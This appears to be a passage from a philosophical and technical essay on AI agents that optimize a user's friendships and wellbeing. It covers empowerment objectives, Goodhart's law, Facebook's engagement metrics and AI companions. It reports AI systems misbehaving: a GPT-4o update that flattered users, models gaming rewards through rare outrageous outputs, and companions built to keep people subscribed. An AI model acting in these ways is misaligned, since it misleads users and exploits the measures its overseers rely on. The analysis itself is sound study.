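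In the simulations, another language model played the programmer on competition problems. Assistants trained this way raised the simulated programmer's success rate by an average of 192% compared with a baseline that Ellis and colleagues had trained without the stopping rule. Ellis and colleagues also asked 18 people to try two assistants for 15 minutes each, without telling them which was which. Fourteen said they would enjoy using the empowering assistant more. The participants accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the other assistant's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted from it.

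The human study compared the trained assistant with the same model without that training, which was limited to short suggestions. The comparison model still made an average of 333 suggestions per person, while the trained assistant made 208, and its suggestions were nearly twice as long. People may have liked the trained assistant simply because it interrupted them less. That is a benefit, but the study did not test whether they had more control over how their programs turned out.

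The shortcut also treats predictable actions as unimportant, which is reasonable for code but risky elsewhere. Ellis and colleagues suggest extending the method to agents that notice when a person would predictably take an action and take it for them. Anyone who knows Mara could predict that she will write to the friend whose mother is in hospital. An agent that classed the message as boilerplate would write it for her, though she needs to do that herself. Her choice of café, by contrast, is unpredictable but hardly matters.

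### When more options leave people worse off

An assistant that gives one person more options can leave another with fewer. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) built small grid worlds containing a simulated user, a simulated bystander and an assistant that could move the boxes blocking their way. They trained the assistant to increase the user's effective empowerment, then compared the bystander's empowerment with its level under a reference assistant, such as one that acted at random. The bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of layouts, depending on the conditions. More capable assistants did not always do more harm, and the result depended heavily on the objective.

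The simulated people in these worlds never adapted to the assistant, whereas real people would. But the mechanism requires little more than scarcity. For example, Mara's agent could keep her Saturday open by provisionally accepting three invitations. Three friends would then each hold a place for her, and two of those places would go unused.

More options can also harm the person who has them. Parfit imagines a driver whose car breaks down in a desert at midnight. He offers the only passing motorist a large reward to drive him home, payable on arrival. But he never does what he believes will be worse for him, and he can't lie convincingly, so the motorist can tell that he would not pay. The driver spends the night in the desert because he can't bind himself to keep his word.

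Effective empowerment gets Ben and Ruth's case backwards. If Ben goes to lunch every Tuesday, his choice is certain, so his effective empowerment over whether they have lunch is zero. If he skips ten lunches out of fifty, and the calculation leaves out which offers he has received, his effective empowerment is about 0.72 bits. An agent that maximized it would have a reason to make him less reliable.

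Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a measure that avoids some of these problems. They object that the older definition has no clear link to whether people can reach their goals. For each goal g that a person might have, they estimate C(g), the probability that the person would attain it by pursuing it, with a discount for delay. They then define the person's power as:

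Power = log₂ Σ C(g)²

The square, which they recommend as a natural choice, rewards reliability. If delay is ignored, four goals that Mara could be certain of reaching give her 2 bits of power, while four goals that she would have an even chance of reaching give her 0 bits, the same as a single certain goal.

The estimates allow for people's limited rationality, so an option that Mara would never find adds little. When the measure combines several people's power, it gives the least powerful the most weight, which should discourage an agent from helping her at her friends' expense. It also counts the power people will have later, so it might favour letting Parfit's driver bind himself, since that is how he gets home. Heitzig and Potham support all this with proofs and stylized cases, and leave experiments to a companion paper. In an earlier paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable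 Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), they cautiously concluded that such an objective might be safer than maximizing people's utility directly.

But the measure fits by-product goods badly. C(g) is the chance that Mara would attain a goal if she pursued it, and for spontaneity in Elster's strict sense that chance is about zero. An agent could therefore remove all spontaneity from her life without lowering her score. The formula also counts every goal equally, so being able to keep a friend of twenty years adds no more than being able to get a particular takeaway. Having options may still help by-product goods arise, because people need some freedom to take up the activities that produce them. But an agent that aimed only at giving Mara options would leave out much of what she asked for.

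The designer of Mara's agent can use different objectives for different cases. The agent could maximize her sleep directly, follow a rule against cancelling on friends for a better offer, and rely on a trained character for cases like the hospital. A requirement to preserve options could limit all three, so that the agent would have to ask before closing off a choice that matters to Mara or her friends.

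## Choosing what to measure: how wellbeing metrics fail when they are optimized

Somebody has to measure how Mara's friendships are going, whichever objective her designer chooses. An agent that maximizes the good case by case needs a score for every plan it considers, and developers who train a character need a score for their reviews. Goodhart's law implies that optimizing the score will cause problems, but how serious they are depends on the kind of error in the score.

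### Picking the plan with the best score

Suppose the agent writes 1,000 plans for an evening with a friend and scores each by the number of warm messages it expects the two of them to exchange afterwards. Let V be what a plan would really do for the friendship and X the error in the score, both measured from their averages:

Score = V + X

Suppose V and X are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. The score then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 random draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning plan scores about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6 above the mean. Picking the top score selects for lucky errors as much as for good plans, so only half of that gain, about 2.3, is real.

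*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general rule for this case. The share of the measured gain that is real equals the variance of the good divided by the sum of the variances of the good and the error. If the error had three times the variance of the good, a quarter of the measured gain would be real.

The score overstates the gain, but choosing by it still helps. A plan picked at random would gain nothing on average, and one picked using a perfect score would gain 3.24. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this form of Goodhart's law, known as regressional, as seemingly the easiest to beat, because ordinary statistics can correct for it. A developer who knows the two variances can halve the forecast. This makes the forecast accurate, but the same plan still ranks first, so the evening gets no better.

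### Rare, enormous errors

In this simple case, considering more plans always helps, but each additional plan helps less. This fails if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are far more common than in a bell curve. For example, a camping trip for twelve people might take 300 messages to organize and do nothing in particular for Mara's friendship. Suppose one plan in a thousand has an error like this, large enough to outweigh everything else in its score. Whenever the list includes such a plan, the agent picks it, and that plan is on average no better than one picked at random.

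| Plans considered | Measured gain, ordinary errors | Real gain, ordinary errors | Real gain, with rare enormous errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

(The last column assumes that the enormous errors also differ enormously from one another, so that the agent learns nothing about V by comparing them.)

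Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a general version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the errors are independent of the good and have much heavier tails, demanding higher and higher scores eventually yields options no better than average. If the errors have light enough tails and the good has no upper limit, demanding higher scores yields better and better options.

Kwa and colleagues also examined a common safeguard in training language models, a penalty for moving too far from the model's earlier behaviour, as measured by KL divergence. They showed that the penalty can fail when rewards are heavy-tailed, because a model can get a huge average reward by doing something outrageous very rarely, which hardly changes its overall behaviour. The reward models they tested, which predict how people would rate an answer, mostly seemed to have light tails, so this may not be a problem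 for such models yet.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimizing a measure does nothing for the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that the tails of the error, meaning the gap between the measure and the goal, determine which form applies.

How hard an agent should search also depends on how much it has learned about what people like. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the real gain grows roughly as:

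√min(log M, K)

Here M is the number of comparisons between two options that the score was trained on, and K is how far optimization may move the system from its starting behaviour. The rule closely fitted the results of experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, in which a large model stood in for human judges. For an agent that picks the best of n plans, K is roughly the logarithm of n, so n should grow roughly in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons. If Mara has told her agent a hundred times which of two evenings she preferred, the agent has little to gain by searching a million plans. More data also helps slowly, since by this rule doubling the gain from a thousand comparisons would take about a trillion comparisons.

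### What the score leaves out

A score can also be accurate about everything it covers but omit something that matters. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the example of a content feed with four valuable features: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. The feed's total value is the sum of the four. Because attention and space are limited, the squares of the four amounts cannot add up to more than 100.

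The designers put only revenue and engagement quality into the objective, because diversity and wellbeing are hard to measure. Suppose the feed starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement quality and 7 units each of diversity and wellbeing, and that no amount can fall below zero.

| Revenue, engagement, diversity, wellbeing | Objective | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 7, 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 | 20 |
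| 7, 7, 1, 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07, 7.07, 0, 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, optimizing the incomplete objective improves the feed, because revenue and engagement were too low. After the midpoint it makes the feed worse, and the last step has the worst trade-off, adding 0.1 to the objective but subtracting 1.9 from the total.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that this is typical. If optimization settles on a final state, everything the objective omits ends up at its minimum. They also showed that optimizing for long enough drives total value below any given level if the goods compete for limited resources, each brings diminishing returns, and an omitted good can get bad enough. If Mara judged an agent on the number and warmth of her evenings, it might phase out the one friend who tells her when she is wrong.

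They propose two remedies. One is to forbid the system from changing anything the objective omits, which is difficult because designers would have to know what they had omitted. The other is to keep revising the objective so that it covers whatever people currently care about most. That works only if the system changes the world slowly enough for people to react. Reviewing Mara's agent every six months would be too slow if the agent could replace half her friends in three months.

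### A perfect measure of a by-product good

A perfect score would cure all these faults, but not the damage that comes from pursuing a by-product good. Let P be the pressure on the good, and c the harm that each unit of pressure does. The good that Mara and her friend actually get is then:

G = V − cP

Suppose P rises by 1 each time the agent considers ten times as many plans, because the evening feels more engineered, and c is 0.8. At 1,000 plans, P is 3 and the damage is 2.4. With the original noisy score, the gain of 2.3 becomes a loss of 0.1. With a perfect score, the agent finds a plan worth 3.24, but the friends get only 0.84 from it. They would have got 0.91 if the agent had considered just 100 plans, so even an agent with a perfect score can do better by considering fewer plans.

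A perfect measure would include the damage, so developers who saw 0.84 where they had expected 3.24 could tell the agent to search less. But the agent could not avoid the damage by picking a different plan, because the damage affects whichever plan it picks. If only some plans felt engineered, a perfect measure would lead the agent to reject them.

The figure of 0.8 is invented, and a real one would be hard to establish. Observing that a good rises and then falls as a system optimizes it isn't enough, because faults in the measure can produce the same pattern. Gao and colleagues saw this in an experiment that used a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller models to imitate its judgements, then used them to choose the best of many answers to a prompt, as many as 60,000 in one test. The large model's rating of the chosen answers improved at first and later declined.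 They point out that independent, normally distributed errors cannot cause a decline, so the smaller models' errors must have been of another kind. Nobody in the experiment could feel managed, so the decline came entirely from faults in the measure.

### From "time well spent" to "meaningful social interactions"

Social media companies have tried several measures of whether their products are good for people. PBS NewsHour reported that Tristan Harris, a former Google employee troubled by apps that kept people constantly on their phones, founded the organization Time Well Spent to press the industry for what he called ethical design. In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg adopted "time well spent" as a goal for Facebook.

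Mark Zuckerberg changed the goal of Facebook's product teams from finding relevant content to producing "more meaningful social interactions", according to Reuters' *Mark Zuckerberg Promises to Make Your Facebook Feed ‘More Meaningful’* (2018). He expected people to spend less time on the site at first. Later that month, Fortune (2018) reported that changes to the feed had cut time spent by roughly 5%.

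One sceptic had coined "time well spent" in a conversation with Harris. In an open letter, *Dear Zuck (and Facebook Product Teams)*, the sceptic argued that people's values concern how they want to act, not the outcomes they want. Someone sending out invitations might have a full room as a goal and writing honestly as a value. The sceptic also argued that software fixes how people deal with one another more tightly than customs or laws do, which leaves them less room to act in the way they value. A count of comments cannot record whether they acted that way.

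Facebook still needed something to count, so it assigned points to interactions. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation based on internal documents, reports that a like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text 5, and a significant comment, a message or a reshare with text 30. Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. These rules did not distinguish kind comments from furious ones.

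Some results were good. People found content from close connections more meaningful, and the long fall in comments slowed. But when Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, many said their feeds had got worse. The head of BuzzFeed, an online publisher, complained to Facebook that divisive material was doing best, citing a post about white people that drew 16,000 comments, many of them arguing about race. In April 2019, two Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated the change had led it to increase its share of negative posts from 50% to 80%.

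The points left out whether people were pleased or angry, as in the feed that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe. The Polish case adds something that their model lacks, because the party changed what it wrote in response to the measure. *Embedded Agency* lists this as adversarial Goodhart, one of four mechanisms. (The others are regressional, extremal, in which optimization pushes a system into unfamiliar territory where the measure no longer tracks the goal, and causal, in which the measure and the goal go together without one producing the other.)

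Facebook's data scientists proposed fixes, including removing a boost for posts that the algorithm predicted people would comment on or share as the posts passed down long chains of reshares. The company did this for civic and health information in spring 2020, after early tests had reduced false content. But according to an internal memo, Zuckerberg would not extend the fix more widely if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". MSI stood for "meaningful social interactions", a metric the company had introduced to make Facebook better for people.

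This case is an imperfect test of a wellbeing metric because the new measure was partly an engagement measure. Likes, comments and reshares had declined through 2017, and the documents show that Facebook also wanted to reverse the decline. The 80% figure is one party's estimate of its own behaviour. A Facebook spokesman denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions, and the company defended the change by pointing out that it had reduced time spent on the site, as NWA Online's *Facebook staffers fault own products* reported.

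### Asking people what they want

Facebook's surveys revealed a problem that its points did not, which suggests ranking content by what users say they want. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a feed that showed the newest posts first. The ranking amplified emotionally charged posts hostile to political opponents, and users said such posts made them feel worse about the other side. Users also did not prefer the political posts the algorithm chose for them.

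When Milli and colleagues ranked posts by users' stated preferences instead, the feed contained less anger and hostility, but it may also have contained more of what users already agreed with. Stated preferences seem to be a better measure than clicks, but they still miss some of what is good for users, because few people will say they want more posts they disagree with, even if reading some would make them wiser.

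Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied the feeds of 715 US users of X. They measured how strongly the algorithm amplified posts expressing different values, and traced the mismatch between the amplified values and users' stated values to tensions in engagement. If that is right, interpreting people's clicks more accurately won't remove the mismatch, because people click on things that conflict with what they say they care about.

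Asking people what they like can go wrong too. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it because the updated model agreed with users and flattered them too readily. OpenAI said that it had relied too much on short-term feedback. Users could rate answers directly, so their preferences didn't have to be inferred from clicks. But a rating given right after an answer records how the answer feels, so flattering answers can score well because they feel good.

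*Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) describes an experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues in which people used either a more or a less sycophantic chatbot for three weeks. Those with the more sycophantic chatbot ended up less satisfied with their in-person social interactions and more likely to return to the chatbot. A company that measured success by return visits would have counted this result as an improvement.

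### When people adopt the score as their own value

In all these cases, the measure drifts away from what people want. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes the reverse, value capture, in which what people want shifts toward the measure. A person starts with values that are rich and hard to put into words, encounters a simplified version of them, usually a number, and begins to base decisions on that instead. For example, a runner who took up the sport for her health might keep running on an injured knee to protect a streak in an app.

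Suppose Mara's agent shows her a closeness score for each friend. At first she treats it as a rough guide. A year later, she feels that a friendship with a score of 62 is failing, and she would rather spend an evening that counts toward the score than sit in silence with someone who has just been bereaved. The pedometers in Etkin's study made walks less enjoyable, but a walker whose values had been captured by the step count would care about the walk only for the steps.

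Value capture is hard to detect because the usual checks still give good results. If developers ask Mara whether the agent is helping her get what she wants, she will say yes, because she now wants a higher score. The measure matches her values, but only because her values changed. To detect this, developers would have to compare her answers with what she told them before she saw a score.

Adopting a measure doesn't always corrupt a person's values, though. A man who notices that he has rung his mother twice this year may start to care more about ringing her, and be right to. The number has probably not replaced what he values if he can still say when it is misleading, for instance because one long call did more good than five short ones.

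Hiding the score from Mara would protect her values but not the developers'. The developers would still look at it every week, and so would whoever decides their bonuses. Facebook's users never saw the points for meaningful social interactions, but the points still influenced which fixes the company would accept.

### The case for measuring wellbeing anyway

The main argument for giving AI systems a measure of wellbeing is that they already optimize something. Ruan and colleagues point out that most current systems optimize proxies such as adoption, engagement, productivity and financial return. A company that refuses to measure wellbeing because the measures are crude will still measure revenue and base its decisions on it. *Positive AI* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2024) adds that psychologists have long studied how to measure wellbeing, and that the concept covers many of the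 harms people worry about.

Van der Maden and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to attribute a change in someone's wellbeing to one feature of a product, and that wellbeing changes slowly while developers optimize software quickly. A developer who cannot wait a year to see whether Mara has closer friends will be tempted to use a measure that changes within days.

Ruan and colleagues propose measuring flourishing in six dimensions: physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary. They suggest building it directly into what AI systems optimize:

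R = αΠ + βF

Π stands for profit, engagement or output, F for flourishing, and α and β for the weight of each, with β growing as AI makes goods more abundant. But they also say that their framework is not ready to serve by itself as a reward function for AI, and they would ordinarily let a company introduce or expand a system only if it met five conditions:

- Overall flourishing is higher than it would have been without the system.
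- No important dimension falls below a threshold agreed in advance.
- No group that the system substantially affects suffers an unacceptable loss.
- The result holds up under other reasonable weights, measures and time periods.
- The system does at least as well as the feasible alternatives.

Ruan and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a company introduces AI into customer support and office work. Output rises by 15% and errors fall by 12%, but the workers lose autonomy, financial security and a sense of meaning in their work. The company would have to redesign the system before expanding it. Ruan and colleagues also describe a benchmark that combines scores with a geometric mean, so that a strong result in one area cannot hide a weak one elsewhere. Scores of 9, 9 and 1 would combine to 4.3, compared with an ordinary average of 6.3.

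Thresholds can help a lot. If the designers of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's feed had required at least 4 units each of diversity and community wellbeing, optimizing the same incomplete objective would have produced a total value of 19.7 instead of 14.1. But they would have needed a way to measure both, and thresholds don't protect goods that the designers didn't think to include.

The conditions work less well for by-product goods. The suggested indicators of relational wellbeing include the frequency of human contact and participation in community groups. Mara's agent could raise both by arranging a week of half-hour drinks. Ruan and colleagues notice a similar problem with loneliness questionnaires, since a person's score can stay the same even when she has fewer people to call when she is ill.

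Like a twice-yearly review, a one-off approval puts less pressure on a measure than an agent's objective does. In the simple case with ordinary errors, a developer who picks the better of two versions of an agent will overestimate the real gain by about 0.4. An agent that picks the best of 1,000 plans will overestimate it by 2.3, and may do so every evening. Ruan and colleagues' conditions are therefore more promising than their formula, which would put that pressure back on the measure.

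The agent can have a target in hours for Mara's sleep, with a few sensible limits. To track her friendships, the developers could ask her twice a year whom she would call if she were ill, and never give the agent her answers. If she listed fewer people than before, they would know to find out what had changed. But if they started keeping whichever version of the agent produced the longest list, they would be optimizing the list themselves, though more slowly than the agent would.

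## When the system itself offers care: the problem of one thought too many

So far, Mara's agent has dealt with her friends on her behalf. Suppose she also subscribes to an AI companion, and one night she tells it that her friend's mother is dying and she doesn't know how to help. The companion replies kindly, and the next evening it asks how the visit went. It isn't misleading a friend, and Mara knows that it is software. But it behaves this way because a company trained it to, and among people the wrong reason for a kindness can spoil it. It is hard to say which reasons do this, and whether a chatbot can have them.

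### The man who saves his wife

The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known account of such a reason. He borrowed a case from the legal philosopher Charles Fried, in which a man can save only one of two drowning people, at no risk to himself, and one of them is his wife. Fried held that nobody's interests should count for more just because of who they are, which seemed to mean that the man should toss a coin. In *An Anatomy of Values* (1970), Fried admitted this would be absurd and looked for a principle that would let the man prefer his wife. The philosopher Daniel Callcut explains that Fried suggested chance had already served as a kind of lottery, since the stranger's spouse could just as easily have been the one in a position to help.

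Williams objected to the search for a principle. Smyth (2018), in *Integration and Authority*, quotes the passage in which Williams compares two thoughts that might move the man to act. One is that the woman in the water is his wife. The other adds that morality permits a man to rescue his wife in such a case. Williams calls this addition "one thought too many". It may be true, and it need not slow him down, but it makes the rescue depend on permission. His wife might have hoped that he would save her without needing it.

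Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, so a companion's extra thought could be recorded in a log. Mara's companion might note that the user is distressed and that its guidelines call for empathy, then write a tender message. Its developers could train it to skip that step and respond directly to the news about the mother. This would satisfy Williams's complaint as he worded it, but the fix seems too easy, because the companion would still be just as much the company's product.

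Smyth thinks Williams focused too much on what the man is thinking as he acts, since most theories of how to act recommend habits that let people respond instinctively. It also isn't absurd to ask what justifies the man's preference, because a moral theorist may reasonably want to explain why he is a good husband. For Smyth, the serious problem is integration, meaning whether the man could accept the justification as part of his own outlook without it conflicting with the simple thought that he loves his wife.

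With an AI companion, it may be that nobody attempts this integration. The company has the justification, perhaps in a business plan, and the companion produces the tenderness.

### The hospital visitor

In *The schizophrenia of modern ethical theories*, Stocker (1976) imagines a patient recovering from a long illness, bored and restless, when a friend comes to visit yet again. The patient praises him for crossing town, and the friend says he is only doing his duty. The patient takes this for modesty, but as they talk it becomes clear that the friend means it. He came because he thought it was right, or because he could think of nobody who needed cheering up more, and not because of the patient.

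Stocker used "schizophrenia" to mean a split between what people value and what motivates them. He argued that people cannot achieve goods such as friendship if they are motivated by what modern ethical theories call valuable, so they must either live with the split or go without much of what makes life good.

The visitor has a worse problem than the husband. The husband would still have a reason to dive in if he stopped thinking about permission, but without his sense of duty the visitor would have no reason to be in the room. Even if he came out of habit, without thinking about duty, he still would not be there for the patient's sake.

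A companion that aims to raise its users' wellbeing looks a lot like this visitor. It attends to Mara because it can do some good by talking with her, and would do the same for anyone who opened the app. But it matters what the visitor claims to be. Volunteers visit strangers in hospital every week, partly out of duty, and patients are glad to see them, because the volunteers don't pass themselves off as old friends. Stocker's objection therefore has more force against a companion that its makers advertise as a friend. In *ChatGPT Is Not Your Friend*, the philosopher Grace Helton (2026) quotes the makers of Replika, one of the best-known companions, who describe it as an "AI best friend".

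### When the thought is objectionable

A common reply to Williams is that the man can save his wife without first asking whether it is permissible, and consider that question later, when he is calm. Railton's Juan, who defends his marriage only when a friend questions it, is this kind of man. According to Marrone's *The Problems of Impartiality* (2018), the philosopher Susan Wolf calls this reply the "Standard View" and rejects it.

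A review of *Luck, Value, and Commitment* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews summarizes Wolf's reasons. She thinks the thought is objectionable whenever the man has it, because it expresses a commitment to act on his love only within the limits of impartial morality, wherever those turn out to be. In her view, people need not be so unconditionally committed to morality, and may sometimes be willing to risk violating it for their families. The reviewer finds her position unstable because it keeps the traditional picture of impartial morality and only restricts its influence.

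Callcut tests the idea by making the man captain of the ship, who must choose between his wife and a group of strangers. His duty to his passengers now seems to forbid saving her. Callcut doubts that a man who deeply loved his wife could simply abandon her, or that he clearly should, and finds it unrealistic and unattractive to suppose that devotion extends only as far as morality permits.

Wolf's reading is more useful to a designer than the version about the moment of action, because it concerns the conditions on which a companion stays attentive. It also implies, oddly, that companies ought to give companions the limit that Wolf finds objectionable in a husband. If Mara asks for help breaking into a colleague's email, her companion should refuse, and one that put its user ahead of any number of strangers would be dangerous. So if Wolf is right about love, a safe companion could not love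 Mara as a husband might, even if it had feelings. It could still be a friend in this respect, since few people expect their friends to commit crimes for them.

A companion that is attentive only while Mara stays profitable also has a condition, but one that protects nobody except the company.

### Care that survives a change of circumstances

Philip Pettit, who wrote with Geoffrey Brennan about the benefits that people lose by calculating, gives a general account of such conditions in *The Robust Demands of the Good* (2015). He argues that friendship requires more than the help a person actually gets. A friend of Mara's must be robustly attentive to her needs, which means the attention would continue if circumstances were different in various ways. Honesty similarly requires a firm disposition to tell the truth, not just a run of true statements. People care about this because they want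 to rely on good treatment, as Ruth wanted to rely on Ben for their Tuesday lunches.

A designer can check this. The table compares how three hypothetical AI companions would probably behave if each were trained to promote something different.

| What changes | Subscriptions | Mara's wellbeing score | Mara's good itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mara is rude and dull for a month | Stays attentive | Stays attentive | Stays attentive |
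| She would do better to talk to it less and see people more | Tries to keep her talking | Lets her go, if the score counts time with people | Lets her go |
| She grieves for a year | Stays, as long as she keeps paying | Tries to cheer her up, because grief lowers the score | Keeps her company and lets her grieve |
| She can no longer afford it | Stops when the company closes her account | The same | The same |
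| The company replaces the model | May change overnight | The same | The same |

The last two rows are the same for all three companions because the outcome depends on the company's decisions. *With Friends Like These* (Lott and Hasselberger, 2025) describes how Luka, the company behind Replika, disabled erotic roleplay in early 2023. Many users were distressed, and one compared the change to losing a best friend. Yet *Human-AI friendship* (Weijers and Munn, 2022) reports that some users find their Replika more reliable than their human friends because it is always there. Both reactions make sense, because a companion's attention hardly depends on the hour or the user's mood but depends heavily on people at the company whom the user has never met.

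*On Love's Robustness* (2018) argues that Pettit's account gives neither necessary nor sufficient conditions for love. Robust care might not be sufficient, because a strong sense of duty could bring the hospital visitor through snow to see a patient he had come to dislike. It may not be necessary either, since a man can love his brother and still fail him under pressure. The table can therefore help identify a bad companion, but a companion could do well in every row without loving anyone.

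### If the objective were perfectly benevolent

Mara's companion raises three separate worries: that its attention serves the company's objective, that its attention serves her wellbeing score, and that no one is there to care. Suppose the developers could give it a perfectly benevolent objective that correctly specified what is good for her.

That would remove the worry about the company's objective, at least while the company kept the new one. Lott and Hasselberger illustrate this worry with a heartless vet who treats animals very well but only for the money, and would harm them just as readily if that paid better. They add that care can be limited or conditional, as care between co-workers often is, without being counterfeit. The vet's care is counterfeit because he values the animals' health only as a means to his fee. A benevolent companion would not treat Mara's good that way, even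 if it stopped talking to her when her subscription ran out.

A benevolent companion would only partly remove the worry about the score. It would aim at Mara's good rather than a stand-in for it, so it would not try to cheer her out of her grief to improve a number. But if its objective were to do as much good as possible for everyone, it would still resemble Stocker's visitor, who goes wherever he can do the most good. An objective that concerned Mara in particular would be closer to friendship, because a friend is supposed to want what is good for her, for her sake.

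The devotion seems less personal if the company gives every subscriber the same companion and changes only the name, but this objection may not be decisive. Parents would have loved a different child if they had had one, and nobody thinks this makes their love for the actual child less genuine. A shared history can make an attachment particular, provided the companion remembers it and responds to it.

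The worry that no one is there would remain in full, because no choice of objective creates someone who can care. It also affects the other two worries, because if the companion has no point of view, it cannot have an ulterior motive, as the vet does, or one thought too many in Williams's sense. The company's employees can have both, so Mara's complaint would then be about them.

### Whether a friend has to be someone

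Philosophers disagree about how much this last worry matters. Helton argues that two individuals can be friends only if each cares about the other, and is disposed by that care to look after the other, for the other's sake. A language model can provide care of a sort, since its words may comfort someone. But on Helton's view it does not care about anyone, because it lacks consciousness, passions and a rich set of values.

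More surprisingly, Helton claims that Mara doesn't meet the conditions either. She may be very fond of her companion, but she cannot look after it for its own sake if it has no interests of its own. A swimming pool is in good condition when people can swim in it, and whoever cleans it is serving the swimmers. Helton thinks a language model's interests, if it has any, derive from people or from its function in the same way. Mara's attitude is not enough whatever the companion is like, Helton argues, because friendship is valuable partly because it is mutual, so it needs someone who can receive care as well as someone disposed to give it.

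Helton acknowledges that this rests on a presumption about language models. One reader asked why models could not have desires, and why desires would not be enough for interests. Replying to another commenter, Helton agreed that we can probably explain a model's behaviour without assuming it has desires, and added that desires seem to require experiences such as pleasure and pain. She pointed out that the human visual system learns and makes complex predictions, but nobody thinks it wants anything. This comparison shows that complexity isn't enough for desire. It will not persuade people who think that any system that behaves in the right ways has desires, because a visual system, unlike a language model, cannot hold a conversation about desires.

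Lott and Hasselberger reach a similar conclusion by comparing a car with a camel. Things can be good or bad for both, but what counts as good condition for a car depends on what people want cars for. A camel's heart and lungs keep it alive whether or not anyone has a use for the animal. They argue that an AI companion is like the car, so caring about it for its own sake makes no sense to anyone who understands what it is.

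Users might reply that they love the character and not the software. Lott and Hasselberger answer with an imaginary chatbot called Lamentbot, which plays a man in despair so that therapists can practise on it. A virus that made the character cheerful would break the product, so what would be good for him, if he were real, differs from what is good for the software. The character is just as much a tool as the program, because the designers made him miserable for a purpose.

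But a thing can have a good of its own even if somebody made it for a purpose. Lott and Hasselberger accept that people breed dogs to be gentle companions and use IVF to have children they will love. They say these dogs and children are living beings, not mere tools, so their argument seems to depend on life more than on purpose. The argument is convincing for staplers, but extending it to every possible AI system would require showing that only living things can have a good of their own. Lott and Hasselberger leave that question open and confine their claim to existing systems.

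Weijers and Munn think two parties can be friends without any particular feelings, as long as they wish each other well and their interactions are, on balance, clearly rewarding. They point out that people with depersonalization disorder may know they value their families without being able to feel it, and it would be harsh to say such people cannot be friends. They also imagine an alien called Spot, who lacks friendly feelings but always helps, and a human called Hamish, who has the feelings but doesn't turn up. Most of us would rather have Spot beside us at an important ceremony.

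In *Can we be friends with AI?*, Munn and Weijers (2023) think software can wish someone well if that person's good is among its goals. Their example is a robot that a programmer has designed to help a child grow up healthy, so it does what is best for the child and not merely what the child says. They add that we cannot observe other people's intentions any more than we can observe software's, and that friendships can be real even when one person has far greater abilities than the other.

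These arguments make a good case that strong feelings are unnecessary, but they are less persuasive on whether there must be someone with a point of view. The patient who cannot feel love for her family still has one, and her family still matters to her. Weijers and Munn also suggest that positive ratings from users could count as rewarding interactions for a chatbot, but spam filters get feedback from users too. They take continued use of Replika as a sign that people find it rewarding, but continued use can also be compulsive, as with slot machines.

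Even on this generous account, a companion's objective matters. Weijers and Munn say that a con artist is no friend to his victim, even if they spend pleasant months together and he feels guilty, because he does not wish the victim well. They suppose that benefiting the user may be a chatbot's main goal, or even its only one. If a company has instead trained a companion to keep people subscribed in ways that harm them, the companion is not their friend either.

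The philosopher Valerie Tiberius, whose book *Artificially Yours* came out in May 2026, takes a middle position. In the University of Minnesota's *Has Being Human Fallen Out of Style?*, she defines an ideal friendship as a close, enjoyable relationship, built on shared activities, between people who care about each other for their own sakes. Chatbots currently cannot care, so they cannot be ideal friends. But many human friendships are not ideal either, and they can still be good because they are useful, fun or instructive. Tiberius thinks chatbots sometimes have this kind of value, though she would consider it dystopian if they replaced human relationships.

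Her position seems the most helpful one for Mara's designer. On her view, the conversation at two in the morning may have been worth having, whatever trials show about companions in general, and no one has to pretend that the companion loved her.

### Human affection also has causes

Some people object that a programmed friend is like a person who has been ordered to befriend someone and can't disobey. Weijers and Munn reply that humans are programmed too. Evolution gave us a preference for smiles over frowns, and our upbringing and circumstances influence whom we like. We didn't choose any of this, but we don't think it makes our friendships fake.

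The reply is right that a cause is not the same as a reason. Evolution may explain why fathers love their children, but a father who gets up at night to comfort his daughter is not trying to spread his genes. Williams objected to the husband's reason for acting, not to the history that made him a loving husband. Similarly, developers may have used a score to train a companion that does not use the score when it talks to Mara. Its training alone therefore does not put it in the same position as the vet or the hospital visitor.

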